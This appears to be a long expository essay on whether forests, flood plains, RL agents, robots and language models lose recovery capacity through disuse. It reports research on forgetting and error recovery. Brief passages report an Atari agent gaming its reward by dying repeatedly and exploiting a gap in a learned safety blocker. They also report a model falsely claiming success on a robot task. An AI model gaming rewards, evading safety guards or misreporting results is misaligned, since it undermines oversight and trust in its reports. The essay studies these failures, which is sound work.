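Spare capacity helps a grid recover, and in the blackout models it can shrink when there are fewer blackouts to prompt upgrades. It shrinks because growing demand uses it up, not because it sits idle, and engineers could add more without waiting for a blackout.

Fire-adapted species are a better candidate for losing an ability they rarely use. Kreider and colleagues argue that suppression harms species that depend on fire and has probably changed natural selection. Most fires that still burn are intense, so selection may favour traits that help a species survive intense fire over those that help with mild fire. Losing the mild-fire traits would be an example of relaxed selection, but their simulation didn't include any species, so it can't show whether this has happened.

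A fair test would compare how well a frequently burned forest and a rarely burned one recover from fires of the same intensity. Researchers would first have to remove the extra wood from the rarely burned forest, or its fire would be hotter.

People behind a levee might forget how to respond to a flood. Ding and colleagues suggest that levees can make people less aware of floods and less prepared for them, but land-use records can't show this. Many residents may also have moved in after the levee was built, and could be badly prepared because they never lived through a flood there rather than because they forgot how to respond.

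Rules can also reduce preparation. *How the 'Safe Development Paradox' Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth*, from the US flood plain managers' association ASFPM, explains that living outside the officially mapped flood zone is cheaper because owners there don't have to buy flood insurance or meet strict building standards. An uninsured owner may just be saving money on insurance the rules don't require.

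Unlike the airline pilots, US firefighters get plenty of practice, but nearly all of it is with fires they can control. They contain 97–99% of fires at under 121 hectares, so they might be less prepared for an extreme one.

Organisations that manage natural resources may become less alert to problems. Holling and Meffe argue that after early success, agencies cut research and monitoring and concentrate on controlling the system more efficiently. According to Holling, forestry staff in New Brunswick believed that spraying had the budworm under control and that there was plenty of wood to harvest. A forest inventory in the late 1970s confirmed computer models' earlier prediction that there wouldn't be enough wood for the existing mills. This fits the idea that success made the staff less alert, but Holling didn't compare their alertness before and after spraying began.

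### Removing the load or practising

Removing an accumulated load makes the next disturbance smaller, but people or species that have lost a capacity can regain it only through practice or renewed exposure.

| System | Load | Ways to reduce the load | What practice or exposure might restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | Dead wood and dense young trees | Thinning, deliberate burning, letting mild fires burn | Species that cope with mild fire |
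| Flood plain | Buildings in the flood's path | Limits on building, moving levees back from the river | Residents' ability to respond |
| Power grid | Lines running near their limits | More capacity or less demand | Operators' skill at restoring power |

Deliberate burning both removes fuel and exposes species to mild fire. If a forest recovers better after several such burns, either effect or both could be the reason. Comparing it with a forest where crews removed the same amount of wood by machine would help to separate the two effects.

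Letting mild fires burn has drawbacks. Kreider and colleagues expect it to cause low levels of smoke more often, and they note that it isn't always safe, particularly near homes. A hotter, drier climate also leaves fewer days when crews can let a fire spread and still expect to control it. Where the progressive policy isn't feasible, their simulations suggest that moving from maximum to moderate suppression would still greatly reduce the bias towards severe fires.

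## Does a learning agent forget dangers it has learned to avoid?

A program that learns by trial and error can lose an ability it clearly had, and researchers can check this by measuring how it responds to the same danger at different points in its training. This differs from the buildup of unburnt fuel in a forest, which can make the forest more dangerous without the trees losing any ability.

In reinforcement learning, such a program, called an agent, observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward. Its aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. One common type, the deep Q-network (DQN), is a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. After each action, training moves the estimate towards

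$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, and $Q(s', a')$ is the network's estimate for taking action $a'$ there. $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If $r$ is 0.5, the highest estimate in the new state is 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the target is 10.4. If the action ends in disaster, no rewards follow, so the target is $r$.

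A DQN learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experiences from which it draws small random batches. This lets the network use each experience many times and breaks up long runs of nearly identical examples. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) describes the usual design, a store of fixed size that drops its oldest entry whenever a new one arrives. A common size is a million entries.

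Catastrophic forgetting happens in a neural network for the same reason the boat autopilot lost its storm setting. Training on one situation changes weights that the network also uses in others. A table with a separate entry for every state would avoid this, but would be far too big for most tasks. The word "catastrophic" describes the forgetting, and a network can forget harmless knowledge this way too.

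### The Sisyphean curse

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first posted in 2016) describes how these pieces can form a loop. An agent learns to avoid a disaster, so disasters become rare in its data. It keeps learning from safe experiences, which change the same weights, so its estimates for the dangerous states drift. Eventually it causes the disaster again, relearns the danger, and the cycle restarts. The curse is named after Sisyphus, the king in Greek myth who must push a boulder up a hill forever. Bursting in adaptive controllers follows much the same cycle.

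A very simple game, Adventure Seeker, shows the problem. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves about 0.01 left or right each turn, with some random noise. The reward each turn equals the player's position, so it increases as the player climbs to the right. But a player who passes either end falls off, and the game is over. The solution is to move right when the position is below some threshold and left when it is above. A DQN soon learned to do this, but as training continued, it collapsed into always moving right.

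The shape of the reward probably made this worse. Moving right leads to more reward everywhere on the hill except at the edge, and the network learns about that exception only from falls. Without recent falls in its data, a network that extends the general pattern will move toward the cliff.

The same thing happened in Cart-Pole, a standard test in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. A perfect player never drops the pole, but the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

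To prevent this, Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability $F$ that a state will lead to disaster within a few moves. Half of each batch it trains on comes from a separate store of dangerous states, which are never discarded. The agent subtracts $\lambda F(s')$ from its target, where $s'$ is the next state and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In Adventure Seeker, $\lambda$ was 40, so a 30% risk of disaster lowered the target by 12.

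With the fear model, every agent stopped falling off the hill within 14 games. In Cart-Pole, a warning five moves before a fall came too late to save the pole, so some agents kept failing while others survived for millions of moves. A 20-move warning worked better. Results on three Atari video games were more mixed. Agents with the fear model scored higher in both *Asteroids* and *Seaquest*, but they died less in *Asteroids* and about as often in *Seaquest*.

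Fear can also make an agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most $\epsilon$, a perfect fear model reduces the average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, this limit is 0.005 when $\lambda$ is 0.5, but 0.4 when $\lambda$ is 40. The guarantee is therefore weak when the fear is strong, unless the best policy enters the danger zone very rarely.

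### How rare do disasters become?

In *Pong*, an Atari game like table tennis, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, counted one catastrophe for every 166 observations while an agent was new to the game. Once it had learned to avoid them, there was about one in 100,000. Their *Pong* agent didn't use a replay buffer, but we can work out what these rates would mean for a standard one, with a million entries and batches of 32:

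| Disasters in the incoming data | Disasters in the buffer, on average | Batches containing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 166 | 6,024 | 17.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.32% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.032% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0032% |

In the last row, the buffer would contain no disasters at all about 37% of the time.

A bigger buffer only slows this down. Suppose an agent meets one disaster per 166 steps for its first 200,000 steps, about 1,200 in all, and then none. Even if it keeps every experience, disasters make up only about one in 83,000 entries after 100 million steps.

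These figures show how rarely the network would see a disaster. Whether that is too rare to keep it from forgetting the danger depends on how fast the rest of the training shifts its estimates. A single disaster can also produce a large correction if the network badly underestimated the danger.

On their toy games, Lipton and colleagues tried choosing catastrophic states more often when they updated the network, but the agent did no better than the ordinary DQN. This suggests that the scarcity of disasters in the data wasn't the whole problem. They concluded that the agent needs information about the danger zone, the states leading up to the disaster. The fear model supplies that information, but it also adds a new penalty, so its success can't show that forgetting was the only problem.

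### Turning off learning

Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent to learn without ever causing a catastrophe. In *Pong*, they counted it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle went near the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the real game. A person watched the agent for about four hours and blocked every such move. A second network, the Blocker, learned to imitate the person and then permanently took over the blocking.

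For comparison, another agent received a penalty for each catastrophe but was no longer blocked. The penalty was larger than anything the agent could win in a game, so an agent that remembered it would have had no reason to cause a catastrophe. Yet this agent's catastrophe rate settled at a low level instead of falling to zero.

To find out why, they counted how often the blocked agent tried to enter the forbidden zone. The agent normally picks its actions at random, using probabilities from its network, so some attempts might have been bad luck. They therefore also made it always take the most probable action, and tested both versions with learning on and off:

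| How the agent chose | Attempts per 1,000 games, still learning | Attempts per 1,000 games, learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the network's probabilities | 12 | 3 |
| Always the most probable action | 79 | 0 |

With learning turned on, the agent attempted more catastrophic actions when the randomness was removed. Turning learning off reduced the attempts with or without the randomness. After the agent had mastered *Pong*, the probability of a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. At 0.3, a catastrophic action could easily be the most probable one, which may explain the figure of 79.

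This is strong evidence that continued learning caused the lapses, but it doesn't show that the lack of exposure was responsible. Testing that would take another agent that kept learning while catastrophes appeared steadily in its data. As with adaptive controllers, freezing helps only if it happens at a good moment, since freezing this network while the probability was 0.3 would have made the danger permanent.

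In *Road Runner*, a game where a bird flees a coyote, Saunders and colleagues' Blocker failed because it had never learned an ability it needed, although the failure looked like forgetting. It kept deaths mostly rare for 16 million frames, and then the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent could earn more by dying and repeating the first level, and it had found a spot at the top of the screen where the Blocker apparently didn't recognise the danger. After the researchers corrected mistakes in the Blocker's training examples and retrained it, deaths fell by a factor of 20.

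Such a guard also takes longer to train when the agent already avoids most catastrophes. In *Pong*, the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes, and the person took 0.8 seconds to judge each observation. With one catastrophe per 166 observations, collecting the examples took about four hours. With one per 100,000 observations, it would have taken 110 days.

### What should a buffer keep?

These experiments used networks that are small by today's standards (the toy-game agents had a single hidden layer of 128 units), but the basic difficulty remains. Saxena and Scheinker (2026) write in *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* that most agents of this type still sample uniformly from the buffer, and that this works less well as learning succeeds. Routine experiences fill the buffer, and the agent rarely trains on the unusual ones before newer data overwrite them.

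One option is to reserve buffer space for old experiences. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives half the buffer to those that differ most from one another. Saxena and Scheinker cite a 2018 study of robot control by de Bruin, Kober and colleagues as evidence that which experiences are kept and replayed can matter as much as how many. But old experiences can also mislead the agent because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, they may come from a policy very different from the current one.

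Saxena and Scheinker instead train the agent more often on experiences that look unusual. In one test, an agent had to learn a route from a side room to a goal in the main room, but only 5% of its 40,000 recorded moves came from the side room and the corridor. With uniform sampling, it reached the goal from 88% of starting points there. With their most effective method, it reached the goal from 99%, although its value estimates for the main room became less accurate.

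The method can miss a rare event that looks ordinary at any single moment. In a second test, a robot arm sometimes had to push a disc around an obstacle. Picking out unusual moments didn't help, but picking out unusual stretches of 24 moves raised the success rate from 49% to 69%. Both tests used fixed recordings, so they show that an agent learns rare situations better when it sees them more often, but not whether this would stop it from forgetting.

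A driving experiment came closer to testing that. Ferguson and Law (2018), in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, trained a simulated car to reach a target while avoiding another vehicle. The car still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of steps. They suspected forgetting, so they saved the starting position of every drive that ended badly and began some later drives from those positions. The network's value estimates changed and the car drove more cautiously, but its average reward didn't improve.

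This null result is hard to interpret. Average reward combines crashes with success at reaching the target, so a cautious car could crash less and still score no better. Forgetting also may not have caused the crashes. The car's position readings had random errors, typically a tenth of the arena's width, and the other vehicle moved randomly, so even a car with a perfect memory would have crashed sometimes.

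### The same loop in language models

Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. In a widely used method called GRPO, the model answers each problem several times. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the method subtracts the group's average from each score. If six of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets +0.25 and each wrong one gets −0.75. If all eight are correct, they all get 0, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

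A solved problem therefore stops contributing to the training signal, much as a disaster that an agent avoids stops appearing in its data. Meanwhile, the other problems keep changing the model's weights.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked forgetting in a model with 8 billion parameters in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*. Late in training, the model was failing about 190 of the roughly 500 test problems it had solved earlier. When they put a few mastered problems back into training, that number fell to about 155.

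They also report that the model gave at least one wrong answer in 269 of 1,275 reviews of mastered problems (21%). This is weaker evidence of forgetting than it seems, because a model that had forgotten nothing and had a steady 97% chance of answering correctly would still make at least one mistake in 22% of eight-answer reviews.

A better test started from a single partly trained model. Qin and colleagues compared reviewing a set of mastered problems immediately with reviewing the same problems 5, 10, 20 or 40 training steps later. The longer the delay, the further the unreviewed version fell behind. This comes close to measuring loss through disuse directly, since the two versions differed in when they practised.

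Devoting about 2% of training to review was enough to raise the average score on eight benchmarks from 60.3 to 64.1. With 10% review, the score was 62.8, perhaps because the extra reviews took the place of new problems.

### Forgetting caused by the order of practice

Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, studied the order in which a model's successes occur. They call the forgetting "endogenous" because it comes from the training process itself. The set of problems stays fixed, but as the model changes, so do its answers and the problems it learns from.

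Researchers saved the successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and used them to train two fresh copies of the starting model. One copy was trained on the answers in their original order and the other on the same answers shuffled, so the training differed only in when each example appeared.

Shen and colleagues split each model's progress into two parts:

$$\text{net improvement} = \text{attained gain} - \text{unrecovered loss}$$

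The attained gain is how far the model's best performance on each problem rose above its starting level, averaged over all problems. The unrecovered loss is how far its final performance fell below that best. For one model learning to program, training in the original order gave a gain of 41.8 percentage points and a loss of 12.4, for a net gain of 29.4. Shuffling the order gave a gain of 37.5 and a loss of 4.3, for a net gain of 33.2.

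The original order caused more loss in all six combinations of model and task, though it still gave better final accuracy in two of them. The extra loss also appeared when Shen and colleagues kept examples from problems the model had answered perfectly, so the disappearance of mastered problems from training can't be the whole cause. Later training can overwrite a skill even if the model practised it often earlier.

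Replaying old successes during reinforcement learning reduced forgetting in seven of eight settings. The exception was a set of letter-and-digit puzzles, where the model trained without replay had little to forget because it stopped improving within about 150 steps. As it forgot how to solve some puzzles, it stopped producing correct answers to them, and a model learns as little from a group of eight or 16 wrong answers as from a group of correct ones. With replay, the model eventually solved 58.6% of test puzzles, compared with 31.8% without.

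This is worse in one respect than the Sisyphean curse, in which an agent that forgets a danger runs into it again and relearns to avoid it, however harmful the encounter. A model that forgets a solution may never produce it again, and then it can't relearn the solution from its own experience.

The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. Shen and colleagues expect the mechanism to persist in larger models, but think they might suffer less because they have more room for separate skills.

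### Is a spare solution a way to recover?

These models mostly forget how to solve familiar problems, which isn't the same as losing the ability to recover. Nobody disturbed them halfway through a task to test whether they could recover. But a model can also lose alternative solutions while still getting the right answer, and an alternative might be useful if the usual solution stops working.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured this with problems that have several correct solutions, such as colouring a network so that no linked points match. Their diversity score is the chance that two correct answers differ:

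$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

where $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that use solution $c$. Two solutions used equally often score 0.5. If the model uses one of them 90% of the time, the score is 0.18.

For a model with 3 billion parameters, training reduced this score in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training, the model could solve 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way. Afterwards, it could do so for as few as 22. The usual reward is the same for every correct solution, so a solution that starts out slightly more likely than the others appears more often, gets reinforced more and becomes even more likely. A solution with a probability of 0.001 appears in only about 1.6% of groups of 16 answers, so training can rarely reinforce it.

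Leading commercial models also give very few different solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol coloured the networks correctly all 1,024 times, but eight answers to the same problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. This range is narrow, but without a measurement from before the model's training, we can't tell whether it was once wider.

To preserve the alternatives, d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct solution the model found and trained the model on all of them equally often. To test how models handled a changed task, they took eight answers from each, removed one option, such as a colour or a recipe ingredient, and checked whether any of the answers still worked. Models trained with the stored solutions were more likely to have an answer that still worked. When none of the eight did, these models found a new solution in fewer attempts.

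Spare solutions are a form of recovery capacity here, and removing an option is the closest thing in these studies to a new disturbance. However, the models trained with stored solutions were also more accurate in general, so diversity may not explain all of their advantage. Training on the examples could have both preserved old solutions and taught the models ones they had rarely used before.

### How well the cases fit the chain

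The agent had met all the dangers in the games before. It had fallen off the same hill or entered the same part of the screen, and had learned not to. Its failures show that it lost what it knew, but not how it would cope with a danger it had never met.

| Case | Less exposure? | Capacity or sensitivity fell? | Did disuse cause it? | Worse against something new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton and colleagues, toy games | Yes | Yes | In part at most, since showing more disasters didn't help | Not tested |
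| Saunders and colleagues, *Pong* | Yes, from 1 in 166 to 1 in 100,000 | Yes, repeatedly | Continued learning did, exposure not tested separately | Not tested |
| Ferguson and Law, driving | Yes, as crashes became rarer | Suspected, not measured | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qin and colleagues, solved problems | Yes | Yes | Probably, since earlier review reduced it | Not tested |
| Shen and colleagues, order of practice | Same total, different timing | Yes | In part, through overwriting | Not tested |
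| d'Aliberti and colleagues, spare solutions | Yes, rare solutions stopped appearing | Yes | Probably | Yes, when an option disappeared, but accuracy also differed |

Remembering an old danger could help an agent learn to avoid a new one if the network represents the two similarly. Researchers could test this in Adventure Seeker by adding a hole in the middle of the hill. They would compare agents that still avoid the edge with agents that have forgotten it. If the first group learned to avoid the hole after fewer falls, forgetting the edge would also have made the new danger harder to learn.

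## Can a model recover from errors that its training data never showed?

The *Pong* agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen before it began to lapse. Many robots and language models instead learn by copying people who rarely make mistakes, so they may never learn to recover from one. A model that never learned to recover can't lose that ability, so its failures aren't collapse caused by success. They can look the same, though, because the model performs almost perfectly until something goes wrong and then fails badly.

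In imitation learning, a program learns how to act in each situation from recordings of an expert. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of steering back from the verge. If the program drifts towards the verge, it sees a view unlike anything in its data. It is then more likely to steer wrongly, which takes it further from the situations it was trained on.

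### How one slip becomes many

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compare two guarantees for a task of $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be how often the policy chooses a different action from the expert. If we measure $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert gets into, the extra cost over the whole task can be as high as

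$$T^2\epsilon$$

If we measure it in the situations that the policy itself gets into, the extra cost is at most

$$uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With an error rate of 0.001, 100 steps and $u = 1$, the first limit is 10 and the second is 0.1.

The number of wrong steps can grow with the square of the task's length when a policy never recovers from a slip. A policy with a 0.1% chance of slipping at each step has a 9.5% chance of slipping within 100 steps, with about half the task left on average when it does. If every later step is also wrong, it gets an average of 4.9 steps wrong across all runs. Doubling the task's length makes a slip about twice as likely and leaves about twice as many steps to get wrong, so the average rises to 18.8. A policy that slips as often but recovers at the next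 step averages only 0.1 wrong steps in 100, and 0.2 in 200.

The second guarantee is useful only if recovery is possible. If a mistake takes five steps to correct, $u$ might be 5 and the limit 0.5. If a robot drops a glass and it shatters, $u$ could be as large as 100, which brings the limit back to 10.

Ross and colleagues get the second guarantee by letting the policy act and asking the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached. They add the answers to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. This method, called DAgger, supplies the recoveries that the original recordings lacked. The comparison between 10 and 0.1 holds only if the policy can copy the expert equally well in these messier situations. The first limit is also a worst case, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) has reopened the question of how errors grow with the length of a task.

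### Robots with and without recovery data

Many robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually train these models on successful demonstrations. For example, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a robotics competition, used demonstrations that "contain almost no recoveries".

*FoRe* (2026) explains how recovery can fail when a robot's gripper closes on nothing. In the demonstrations, an arm in that position always went on to carry the object away. A policy that relies too heavily on the arm's position may therefore move the empty gripper to the destination instead of trying the grasp again. Allowing more time rarely helps. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), doubling the time limit on a set of long tasks raised the success rates of three models by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage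 points.

*LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 2,000 situations in which robot models had failed during simulated tasks, then started new runs from those situations. A model called OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 94–98% of ordinary runs but only 16–33% of runs that began from a failure. It recovered most often when it only had to repeat the failed action, and least often when it first had to clear away an obstacle that the failure had created. Part of the gap may exist because the failures made the tasks harder, for example by leaving a bowl on its side.

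Three groups of results show the effect of adding recoveries to the training data. In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) taught real robots four tabletop tasks. After 50 successful demonstrations of each task, the robots never succeeded from a failed starting position. Adding 300 recordings of people doing the task successfully didn't change that, but adding 50 robot recoveries raised the success rate to 52.5%. The rate reached 85% when the researchers also added 300 recordings of people recovering and a method for applying them only when the robot needed to correct something.

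The 50 recoveries also doubled the amount of robot data, which could account for some of the gain. *CARE* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by replacing ordinary recordings with an equal number of corrections.

| Study and model | What the figure measures | Without recoveries | With recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, real robots | Success from a failed start | 0% | 52.5% |
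| Xiao and colleagues, π0 | Success from a normal start | 31.6% | 40.8% |
| Xiao and colleagues, π0-FAST | Success from a normal start | 11.8% | 20.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT | Success from a failed start, average of four task sets | 23.0% | 25.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, GR00T N1.5 | Success from a failed start, average of four task sets | 17.8% | 21.2% |

The gains in the last two rows are small even though Liu and colleagues collected 3,184 recoveries. A likely reason is that their tests covered 130 tasks and left out the situations used in training. The failed starts in the tabletop experiment varied, but they were of the same general kind as the recoveries the robots had learned from. Recovery data may therefore help mostly with the kinds of error it contains.

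The source of the errors used in training also matters. Xiao and colleagues compared training on corrections for random errors with training on corrections for errors like those the robot had actually made. With the same number of corrections, π0 succeeded 44.4% of the time after training on random errors and 56.6% after training on the robot's typical errors. This fits the idea behind DAgger, that a learner needs correcting in the situations its own actions lead to. Both versions also had a monitor that signaled when the robot should correct itself. On real robots, the full system raised π0's success rate from 30.8% to 50.0%.

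A robot can also find corrections through practice. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) started with policies that had seen one demonstration, some of which succeeded less than 5% of the time. Imitating their own successes didn't give the policies enough variety to improve, but reinforcement learning did.

### Errors that nobody demonstrated

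General-purpose AI models can sometimes recover from a problem without a demonstration. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 40 simulated tasks built around hidden traps that make the obvious approach fail. In one, a card lies too flat on a board for the gripper to pick up, so the robot has to slide it over the edge first.

Robot policies trained only on successes solved at most 16.1% of their tasks at the first attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved 50.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 47.5%, without any training on these tasks. In most of their successes (87% for GPT-6 Astra and 68% for Claude Opus 5.5), the model made an error and then repaired it. The two general models attempted a wider set of tasks, but they did at least as well as the robot policies in every shared category.

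Adding failed runs, labelled as failures, to the robot policies' training made the policies worse. The number of tasks one policy solved within three attempts fell from six of 31 to one. Recovery data can still help because it shows how to correct a failure, which a recording of the failure alone doesn't. The failed runs also took up training time that would have gone to successful ones.

The general models often failed because they misread the evidence. In one task, a nearly invisible lid covered a box. Opus 5.5 detected that the arm kept stopping early, but took this to mean that the cube had reached the bottom. It then reported success while both cubes lay on the lid. When Xie and colleagues told fresh copies of the model the hidden cause of earlier failures like this one, the model's success rate rose from 43% to 93%. The copies could already carry out the recovery, so they mainly lacked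 sensitivity to signs that their first explanation was wrong.

### Correcting other people's mistakes

Language models also begin as imitators, because they learn to predict the next word of existing text. When they write, each word becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake can lead to more.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct a mistake differently depending on who seems to have made it. In one version of the test, the user says that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the same statement appears as the start of the model's own answer, and the model continues from there. The measure is

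$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}$$

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but 20% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 75%. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%.

These models could correct many of the errors, since they did so when the errors came from a user. Adding "Wait" after the error shrank the average blind spot by 89.3%. Their main problem was therefore starting a correction, whereas the tabletop robots seemed to lack the necessary movements.

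Tsui traces the failure to training data. In several collections of example answers that developers use to train ordinary chatbots, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training one model on 5,306 examples from the collection with 30 reduced its blind spot by 76%. The model became better at correcting mathematical errors even though over 98% of the examples weren't about mathematics, so the habit of correcting errors carries over between subjects.

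The 64.5% doesn't measure how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use, because Tsui inserted the errors. When models were given their own uncorrected errors as if a user had made them, they caught only 4.3–10.8%. They may have been unable to fix the rest. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) similarly found that four open models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when told where the error was.

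Other results suggest the blind spot is less universal. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that ordinary models, including Llama 3.3 70B, often recovered from errors researchers had inserted into their reasoning. Tsui's blind spot figures for that model, 32–69% depending on the test, are also compatible with many corrections. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) offers a rival explanation, attributing the blind spot to how errors spread through a model's internal calculations. Both explanations could be true, since training data shape those calculations.

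### Has reinforcement learning closed the gap?

Reinforcement learning can provide the practice that clean examples lack, because it lets a model make its own mistakes and rewards it for still reaching the right answer. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) tested this by changing one digit in each of 193 partly finished solutions and having a model continue from there. The model recovered without announcing a correction in 7.8% of cases before reinforcement learning and in 40–46% afterwards. Counting every kind of recovery, the trained model succeeded in about half the cases or slightly fewer.

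Supervised training can achieve much the same if its examples contain enough corrections. After further training on a reasoning model's output, Llama 3.3 70B's blind spot fell to 11% on the simplest of Tsui's tests and disappeared on the other two. Artificial mistakes seem to be a poor substitute for real ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into worked answers and trained models to fix them, but the models barely improved. Even when they caught their own mistake, they often repeated it. Like the robots that had practised on random errors, they had trained on different mistakes from the ones they made.

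The gap has narrowed but hasn't closed. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections that follow an obvious contradiction from those that a model makes before any visible error. Reasoning models regularly made the second kind, which was rare in ordinary models. Yet a much newer model failed to deal with the lid on the box. Outsiders also can't repeat Tsui's test on most commercial models, because the developers don't let users write the start of the model's answer.

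### What would count as a real loss?

To show that a model can lose the ability to recover from errors through disuse, researchers would need to start with a model that can recover from an error and train two copies of it further. One copy would see only clean successes, and the other would get the same amount of training with recoveries mixed in. The first copy would have to lose the ability while the second kept it. No study appears to have done this.

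The effect of "Wait" makes such a loss plausible. Tsui suggests that the word works partly because models learned to associate it with rethinking during their earlier training on general text. Later training on polished example answers might have suppressed the habit of rethinking, but the experiments with "Wait" didn't test the models before that later training.

*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) provides the closest measurement. Before further training, a reasoning model backtracked 24.2 times per answer. It backtracked 14.4 times after supervised training on worked examples and 23.9 times after reinforcement learning. The drop after supervised training appeared in both right and wrong answers, so having fewer mistakes to correct doesn't fully explain it. But backtracking less often doesn't necessarily mean recovering less often, since some of the original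 backtracking may have been useless.

Two results from robots, however, suggest that more ordinary training need not weaken recovery. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* reports that recovery data helped on single tasks early on, but that the main policy closed most of the gap as its ordinary training continued. In the trap experiments, Xie and colleagues tested one policy on three versions of each of 31 tasks. Within three attempts, it solved 19 of the 93 versions after 30,000 steps of training on successes, and 20 after 50,000. Its first-attempt successes fell from 11 to 8, a change too small to mean much. Both studies measured success on whole tasks, so better ordinary performance could hide a decline in recovery.

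Narrow training can erase a robot's other abilities. In *RECALL* (2026), a robot model trained only on new recoveries succeeded at 56.4% of the tasks it was supposed to retain, compared with 95.6% when the training also included its old data. Training only on clean successes could similarly erase a model's ability to recover from errors, but only if it had already learned some recoveries.

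## Does long training on one kind of data make a network worse at coping with another?

The robot model that trained only on new recoveries forgot many of the tasks it had already practised. Training on one kind of data would do wider damage if it also made a network worse at handling kinds it was never trained on.

A network can handle a distribution shift with the parameters it already has, or it can learn from the new data. These abilities need separate tests, because a network that does badly on unfamiliar data may still learn from it quickly.

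Developers usually build a model in two stages. They pretrain it on a very large and varied collection of data, then fine-tune it on a smaller collection suited to a particular job. Fine-tuning can overwrite what the model learned in pretraining, because the model keeps learning from data that lacks most of the earlier variety.

### An advantage that fades during fine-tuning

Image classifiers usually make more mistakes on a new set of test images than on images from the source they trained on. The drop is regular enough to predict. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, worked out the pattern for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers later collected in nearly the same way. If a model gets a share $x$ of the CIFAR-10 test images right, its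 predicted share on CIFAR-10.1 is

$$\beta(x) = \text{logit}^{-1}\big(0.8318\,\text{logit}(x) - 0.4736\big)$$

where $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. Effective robustness is how far a model's real accuracy under shift exceeds the prediction:

$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}})$$

Suppose a model halfway through fine-tuning scores 90% on CIFAR-10 and 83% on CIFAR-10.1. The formula predicts 79.5% on CIFAR-10.1, so the model's effective robustness is 3.5 percentage points. By the end of fine-tuning, it scores 97% and 92%. The formula now predicts 91.8%, so the model's effective robustness has fallen to 0.2 points, even though it gets more of the CIFAR-10.1 images right.

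Pretrained models gained effective robustness early in fine-tuning, then lost it after a peak. On two test sets that differed more from the training images, they kept some of it to the end of fine-tuning. Networks that started from random weights never had a significant amount. When its effective robustness peaked, one model correctly classified 237 images that every standard model in the comparison had misclassified.

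But accuracy on the shifted images kept rising while effective robustness fell, so the models lost only their advantage over other models with the same ordinary accuracy.

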